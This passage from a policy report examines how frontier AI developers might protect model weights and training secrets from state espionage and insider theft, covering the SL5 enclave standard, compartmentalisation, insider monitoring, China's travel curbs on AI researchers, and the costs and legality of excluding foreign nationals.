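The votes are a rough measure. A yes vote does not show how confident the expert was or how often the attack happens, and with only 20 voters, one vote changes a result by 5 percentage points. The results also depend on who took part. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought measures such as soundproofing and shielding against radio signals were essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. Readers cannot tell how close the votes were, because the appendix that the study cites for the full scores discusses how to divide secrets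 and contains no scores.

The participants agreed much more about ISL1 and ISL2. Even those who disagreed about higher levels generally accepted that the measures were costly and necessary to protect against states. RAND leaves each company to decide whether its secrets justify that cost.

### Making a traveller's laptop useless for stealing weights

The most detailed public plan for protecting weights from a leading state is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft lists security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors but notes that they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

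The standard would put a company's most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only software the company has tested and approved with a cryptographic signature. Each enclave would occupy a single building. Staff could use the isolated network only from specially built rooms, where the standard would ban wireless devices.

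Under this design, a researcher in a hotel could not connect to the weights. A thief who stole the researcher's laptop, password and security key could not connect either, because no connection leads from the internet to the enclave. The server-only rule at SL2 gives less protection, since a stolen login may still give access to the server that holds the weights.

The standard also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, using hardware that software cannot override. The time needed to send out a model is

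$$t = \frac{8S}{B},$$

where $S$ is its size in bytes and $B$ is the limit in bits per second. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure for the limit. At one megabit per second, a 2 TB model would take 185 days to leave, even if the thief used the entire connection and nobody noticed. A thief who first compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4 would need 46 days, so the company has to set the limit with compression in mind.

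A low limit also slows legitimate work. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 English words a second, which may be too little for a company whose models do much of its research. The standard suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. The limit does almost nothing to protect training secrets, because a 100-kilobyte recipe would get through in less than a second.

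The company would have to use encrypted drives for transfers that exceed the limit. Someone would then be carrying weights between buildings, and the company would need to send the decryption key separately so that a thief could not read the drive.

Important operations on the weights would need approval from two people, including at least one specially vetted custodian. If a foreign official threatened a custodian during a trip, the custodian could not copy a model alone after returning home. The rule offers less protection if the second person approves requests without checking them, or if the same adversary has recruited both people.

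The standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. Everyone would complete a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months for staff at the lowest level and every 13 months for those at the highest. It would also interview staff at the top two levels and their referees. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above would also have to give notice of travel.

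These levels could miss some of the people who most need travel advice. A researcher who designs training methods but never handles weights might have a low sensitivity level and still know enough to help a rival in conversation. The company would need to consider what people know as well as what they can access.

Companies cannot search intelligence files when they screen staff, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet people well enough without government help. It is also unclear how to screen non-American staff to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is feasible under privacy law in California and Illinois.

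The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that frontier developers' current best practice falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), and that they will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. The research programme MATS reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

### Dividing secrets among teams

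Companies can't put everything their researchers know in an enclave, but they can limit how much each person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and treat it as the main principle for protecting insights.

In a fictional example, Dr. Chen chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power, and Dr. Chen needs to know how its efficiency depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to a laptop. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends only a summary of how the data affects the recipe's efficiency.

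At ISL3, the teams have code names, and a monitored system records the transfer of the summary. At ISL4, two people approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Dr. Chen's copy. At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and two people carry the summary over on a drive.

ISL2 probably reduces travel risk the most. If Dr. Chen went to a conference after receiving only the summary, neither a skilled questioner nor an officer with a copy of the laptop's contents could get the recipe. The later steps make it harder to steal from other teams and easier to trace a leak, but they do little more to limit what a questioner could learn from Dr. Chen.

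In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which limits who may know about a project. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared spaces. This rule is also simple to follow when travelling, because nobody staff meet at a conference belongs to the project.

Dividing secrets into compartments can slow research, because improvements often depend on combining ideas about data, network design and training. Two teams may also unknowingly repeat the same failed experiment. Fewer people can spot a mistake or a safety problem in someone else's work, so the company needs a reviewer who can see across the compartments. That reviewer becomes an especially valuable target when travelling.

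### Monitoring and its false alarms

At ISL3, RAND recommends that companies use software that learns how each employee normally works and alerts the security team to large changes. It might flag an engineer who usually opens ten documents a day but has opened 500, or one who has started reading another team's code. It can catch misuse of a legitimate account, which a password check cannot.

Malicious insiders are rare, so most alerts will concern innocent people. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, three of whom are stealing secrets. Its software flags 90 percent of thieves each month and only 1 percent of everyone else. It would then flag about 2.7 thieves and 30 innocent employees, so the chance that a flagged person is a thief is

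$$\frac{2.7}{2.7 + 30} \approx 8\%.$$

If each month's false alarms fell at random, more than one in ten innocent employees would be flagged at least once over a year. An alert therefore justifies discreetly checking the logs, but not accusing the employee.

Travel can produce many of these false alarms. A researcher preparing for a conference may download several papers and slides the night before, then log in at 3 a.m. California time from an unfamiliar network. A monitoring team that knows about the trip can expect this pattern, but it shouldn't ignore everything the traveller does, because an insider could choose the same week to copy files. The team can compare the activity with the approved travel plan, so that a login from the conference city raises no alarm but a download of the training code does.

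At ISL4, the company would combine building records, information about unusual meetings and travel to high-risk places, and even the content of messages. The system would be fairer and more useful if a trip alone, such as a yearly family visit, never prompted an investigation.

Employees' behaviour can also help identify insider threats. NIST's guidance on insider-threat programmes, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, points to compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow persistent resentment and conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using personnel records can raise serious privacy concerns. Many resentful employees never steal anything, and treating complaints as a security warning gives employees a reason to stop raising them.

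Monitoring can also make behaviour worse. In 2022 Chase Thiel and colleagues reported an experiment with 200 American employees, in which the half who knew they were under surveillance cheated more on a task. The researchers concluded that monitored people felt less responsible for their conduct, though treating them fairly reduced the effect. The experiment did not involve AI researchers or theft of secrets, but it is a reason to explain what the company monitors and let staff challenge mistakes.

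Developers may increasingly use AI for this work. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's safety roadmap includes a goal to record all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse the records for insider threats. This could help reviewers handle more alerts, but it would not necessarily reduce the share that are false. The records would also need strong protection, because they would describe the company's most secret work in one place.

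RAND's ISL4 includes an older and less intrusive check, borrowed from banks. People with powerful access must take holidays while someone else does their job, because hidden schemes are often discovered when the person running them is away. A business trip can serve the same purpose if the company suspends the traveller's access and appoints a deputy.

### When someone leaves

RAND's exit procedure applies from ISL2 upward. The company promptly cancels the departing employee's access to systems and buildings and collects their devices. It asks them to confirm that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality. In light of the Ding case, a developer should also review at least a year of logs.

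If an employee resigns while abroad, the company can cancel their logins immediately but may have no practical way to recover their laptop. Having them travel with a device that holds few files limits how much data is lost with it.

The SL5 draft would restrict what staff at the highest sensitivity level can do after they leave, to protect the secrets they remember. However, California generally does not let employers stop people from joining a competitor. A company there can enforce a promise to keep particular secrets, and it can offer to pay a departing researcher for a few months of leave while the most time-sensitive secrets lose value.

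Harsh exit terms can damage trust among the staff who remain. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares departing employees had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the terms. An exit agreement is easier to defend if it protects specific secrets and explicitly permits reports to regulators. Staff who consider the agreement fair also have less reason to hide a planned move until their last day.

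## How far should travel and foreign staff's access be restricted?

A company that has limited what its travellers carry and what each team knows can also bar foreign nationals from its most secret work, or stop the people who do that work from going abroad. China reportedly restricts travel by some researchers at private AI firms, and American officials have considered restricting foreign employees' access to models. Such rules might prevent some thefts, but nationality is a poor predictor of who will steal, and a developer would lose some of its best staff.

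### How China's travel limits grew

Beijing has publicly confirmed two measures: an order cancelling Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus and a regulation on leaving the country. Almost everything else comes from news reports citing unnamed sources.

China had long limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. In early March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Around the same time, insiders said that DeepSeek employees who worked on its models had to surrender their passports, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The insiders did not make clear how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 staff the rule covered, or whether the company or the state had imposed it.

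Manus had already moved its headquarters and core team from China to Singapore when Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which relays a Financial Times report based on three unnamed sources. Nobody had charged them with anything. Both men lived in Singapore, so they could not go home after the meeting.

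On 27 April the agency publicly ordered the parties to undo the sale. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, but no one appears to have publicly confirmed that the two men have left China.

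Reported travel limits on staff at private firms grew in May 2026. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to the country rather than by seniority or employer. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but did not need permission. The responsible ministry and both companies did not respond to Bloomberg, and the number of people affected is unknown. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites the same report as saying that researchers were handing in their passports, but Bloomberg's text mentions this only at state-owned firms.

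By late September, the approval rule reportedly covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). If an executive's family has to stay behind, the executive has a strong reason to return.

The published regulation is narrower than these reports suggest. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) confirms that the premier signed it and that it would take effect on 15 September. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, stress that officials may impose its technology-related exit ban only on a citizen who has broken a rule, not merely because of the person's job or employer. They add that the regulation creates no general approval system, though it sets no fixed length for such a ban. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the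 Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, describes the regulation more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans when national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule.

The wording partly supports both readings. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the technology clause applies only to someone who has violated a rule, but the rules it covers include "other regulations" that it does not name. Neither reading explains why a researcher who has broken no rule would need permission for a holiday, so the reported approval list probably rests on some other authority.

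The regulation also lets officials withhold notice of a ban if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Chinese citizens cannot look up whether they are under a ban and often find out only when they try to leave, according to Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*, a BBC report. CISTEC notes that an older law also allows China to stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case, which could involve a breach of export rules.

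No public evidence shows whether these limits have reduced leaks. They keep researchers away from dinners abroad and foreign border officers, but they do not stop anyone from sending a file or answering a recruiter's message from home. They may also encourage engineers to move abroad early, before their work becomes important enough that they need permission to leave. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that China had done well at bringing talent home, but that the moves back might now be "one way journeys".

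### The case for excluding foreign nationals

According to a report in The Information cited by Khawam and Schnabel, the Trump administration discussed barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but left the idea out of a June 2026 executive order because of industry objections. Anthropic's foreign staff still briefly faced such a bar that month under the Commerce Department's letter.

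The best argument for excluding foreign nationals is that they are more likely than citizens to have relatives living under a foreign government, which can easily threaten those relatives to coerce them. A background check looks for debts, lies and suspicious contacts. An honest engineer will pass it, but the check is little help if officials in the engineer's home country later threaten to jail a parent. A company could also limit the exclusion to a few posts, such as those with permission to copy model weights, and leave all other work open.

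The law already comes close to requiring developers to exclude some foreign staff from certain work. Khawam and Schnabel note that American policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. A developer may therefore have to keep employees who are Chinese nationals out of tests that try to make a model produce weapons designs.

But an exclusion based on the export-law definition of a foreign person would not have covered Linwei Ding, because he was a permanent resident. It probably would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan either, because he was waiting for a citizenship interview, which normally requires permanent residence. Limiting posts to citizens would have excluded both men, but not Robert Hanssen, Ana Montes or Ahmad Abouammo, who were all US citizens.

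Larger counts show the same problem. In a 2021 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Alex Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who spied in the United States for states or companies between 1990 and 2019. About 60 percent were foreign-born, far more than their share of the population, but 583 were born American. The foreign-born group also includes naturalised citizens, whom a citizens-only rule would admit. Like the AI cases, these figures partly reflect where investigators looked.

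Citizenship does not stop a hostile state from pressuring someone through their family. A naturalised American's mother in Tehran is as exposed to threats as the mother of someone on a visa. Excluding foreign nationals would deny access to a Canadian engineer with no relatives outside Canada, even though no hostile state has an obvious way to pressure them.

A hypothetical company shows how exclusion compares with simply giving fewer people access. Suppose 1,000 people can reach its weights, 600 of them foreign nationals. Suppose also that each foreign national has a 0.2 percent chance of stealing them in a given year, twice the chance for a citizen. The company should then expect

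$$600 \times 0.002 + 400 \times 0.001 = 1.6$$

thefts a year. Excluding every foreign national reduces that to 0.4. Cutting access to the 100 people who most need it, with the same mix of nationalities, reduces it to 0.16. Filling those 100 posts only with citizens would reduce it further, to 0.10, which prevents about one more theft every 17 years.

These rates are invented, and a single theft of weights could be serious enough to justify the last step. But most of the gain comes from reducing access, which requires no judgement about nationality. The gain would be smaller for training secrets, because many more people need to know them.

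### What exclusion would cost

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Khawam and Schnabel. Excluding foreign nationals would affect fewer than 70 percent, because the figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. No company has published its own numbers. Khawam and Schnabel also cite a count in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The country that most worries American officials is therefore also one of the main sources of the people American companies want to hire.

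The closest precedent for a broad crackdown is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Most of the academics charged were accused of hiding Chinese funding or posts, not of spying, although Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) describes the programme as charging dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with espionage and then dropping nearly all the charges. Prosecutors dropped or lost many of the cases against academics, but a jury convicted the US-born Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his ties to China.

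In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues used the addresses on published papers to track departures of US-based scientists of Chinese descent. They found that departures rose by 75 percent after the programme began, and that about two thirds of those who left went to China. They also analysed a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

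The programme probably contributed to the departures, but the study cannot show how much. Other possible causes in the same years were the pandemic, violence against Asian Americans and better-paid jobs in China. The people most worried about the programme may also have been the most likely to answer the survey, and many people who consider leaving never do.

AI researchers seem to have been more inclined to stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. A decline in new arrivals may be a greater concern. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, but does not explain the method behind the figure or the cause of the decline. A rule that takes away a researcher's main project could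 also have a stronger effect than prosecutions of professors in other fields.

### What discrimination law allows

American employment law permits some rules based on immigration status but very few based on national origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from favouring citizens over refugees, asylees and most permanent residents in hiring, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. This protection does not extend to people on temporary work visas.

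A developer could therefore probably reserve a post for citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees, but it would risk a legal claim if it used that rule to keep out people from one country. It normally could not reserve the post for citizens just because it thought that was safer, or reject an American because she was born in Shanghai. People on temporary visas may be the easiest group to exclude, but someone in Ding's position would not be among them.

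Citing export rules does not always protect an employer from a discrimination claim. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to hire them. SpaceX had said that export law limited whom it could employ, but that law treats refugees and asylees like citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025 without a ruling on whether SpaceX had discriminated.

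Title VII has an exception for jobs that require a security clearance under a statute or presidential order. A company that copies the government's clearance standards on its own initiative does not get that exception. Developers that want to apply clearance rules to AI research would therefore have a stronger legal position if the government required those rules.

### Vetting people by risk

Khawam and Schnabel propose matching the depth of a check to the harm a person's access could do. Most foreign staff would need only a check of their immigration status and government blacklists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether those models can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about regular travel, business interests and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a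 government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, a review of their finances and foreign ties, and continuous checks afterwards.

This approach would not automatically exclude a Chinese engineer, and it could quickly clear the Canadian with no risky ties. It would also give a company some chance of noticing undisclosed business interests like Ding's. But the proposal mainly concerns foreign staff. To catch citizens who steal, the company would have to ask everyone with the same access the same questions. Asking everyone would make the checks easier to defend in a discrimination case, although questions about relatives abroad would still affect immigrants more.

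California law requires an employer that hires an investigator to check a candidate to tell the candidate the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counter-intelligence assessment of themselves.

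The federal government may be able to help companies vet staff. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before the June letter, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists help with personnel vetting among the options. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. An employee might then lose their job because of an error in a file that neither they nor their employer could read, so this arrangement would need an independent person who could read the file and hear an appeal.

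The government has struggled to vet large numbers of people. A May 2025 inspector general's report found that the Pentagon had two people overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards, according to Military Times. If each spent 2,000 hours a year on this alone, they would have about nine minutes per award. The Pentagon now plans to use automated screening, but university representatives say earlier AI-assisted reviews produced false conclusions about collaborations with China. AI developers have far fewer people to check, and only a small share of those people would need the deepest review.

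Vetting can identify employees who could be pressured through their families, but it cannot remove that risk. Having parents in Shanghai, for example, gives others a way to pressure an engineer but is not evidence of disloyalty. The company could require a second person to approve anything the engineer does with weights, and promise help if anyone makes a threat. It could also pay for the family to meet in a third country, so that the engineer doesn't have to choose between the job and seeing elderly parents. Chinese exit rules might prevent some relatives from coming, however.

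Background-check files are dangerous to keep. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and officials blamed China. Similar files on AI researchers would let a spy identify which researchers have debts and which have relatives within the spy's reach.

### Keeping research open and accepting some leaks

The third position is that a developer gains more from open research than it loses through leaks. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether to restrict scientific exchange with the Soviet Union and preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead by doing better research. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted NSDD-189, a policy of leaving fundamental research as unrestricted as possible and classifying the exceptions.

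The argument fits algorithmic insights fairly well. Researchers lawfully take know-how to new employers, rivals rediscover methods, and many ideas lose value within a year or two. Suppose leaks give a rival two extra months of progress each year. Restrictions that stopped every leak would increase the developer's lead only if they slowed its own progress by less than two months a year, or about 17 percent. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of either effect, so experts who think restrictions slow research too much and those who think leaks are worse are both relying on judgement.

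Openness works equally well whether a potential leaker is a citizen or a foreigner. It also gives families some protection, because spies have no reason to threaten a researcher's parents to get a method that has already been published. But it does not protect people who still hold secrets, and frontier developers keep many.

The argument is weakest for weights and for methods that make dangerous abilities easier to acquire. If a stolen model helps someone carry out a serious attack, the developer's lead over its rivals does not undo the harm. Few researchers need their own copy of a frontier model's weights to collaborate, so guarding the weights limits openness less than guarding ideas does. A company could publish or freely discuss much of its research while giving very few people, of any nationality, access to the weights.

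### Cleared staff and on-site housing

ISL5, the strictest option in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, would restrict employees' daily lives as well as their access to sensitive work. Only people cleared under one country's system could work with the most sensitive insights, and the company would not routinely share them with foreign colleagues or governments. US security clearances normally require citizenship, so a US developer that adopted this rule would have to move permanent residents as well as visa holders off some of its most important research. Permanent residents usually wait five years before they can apply for citizenship.

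Housing staff on or beside the site, another ISL5 option, would reduce unsupervised contact with outsiders and make it easier to monitor and protect people who hold critical knowledge, according to the study. But it would also require partners and children to move, and many researchers could avoid the arrangement by taking a job with a competitor.

The experts disagreed about physical security, and they were also sharply divided over measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture. Neither side generally denied that the threat was real or that strong security would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption, a question that more expertise in physical or network security cannot answer.

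The study does not say which secrets would justify ISL5, but it warns that secure buildings and clearances can take years to arrange, so a company that waits until it is sure it needs them will be late. A company could plan the buildings and agree a vetting process with the government now, without yet asking anyone to move or give up travel.

Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, used a version of this arrangement during the Second World War. Scientists lived with their families behind a fence, and censors read their mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, still gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, and two Americans, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed on secrets. Hall contacted Soviet agents and Greenglass handed over notes while each was on leave in New York, and Fuchs met his courier on trips to Massachusetts and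 Santa Fe.

Stricter travel rules might have stopped some of those meetings. Excluding foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, but not Hall or Greenglass. The wider bomb project would also have lost Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. The town stayed closed until 1957, but many of the wartime scientists lived behind the fence for less than three years and left soon after the war. An AI developer would be asking its researchers to accept similar restrictions in peacetime, with no end date.
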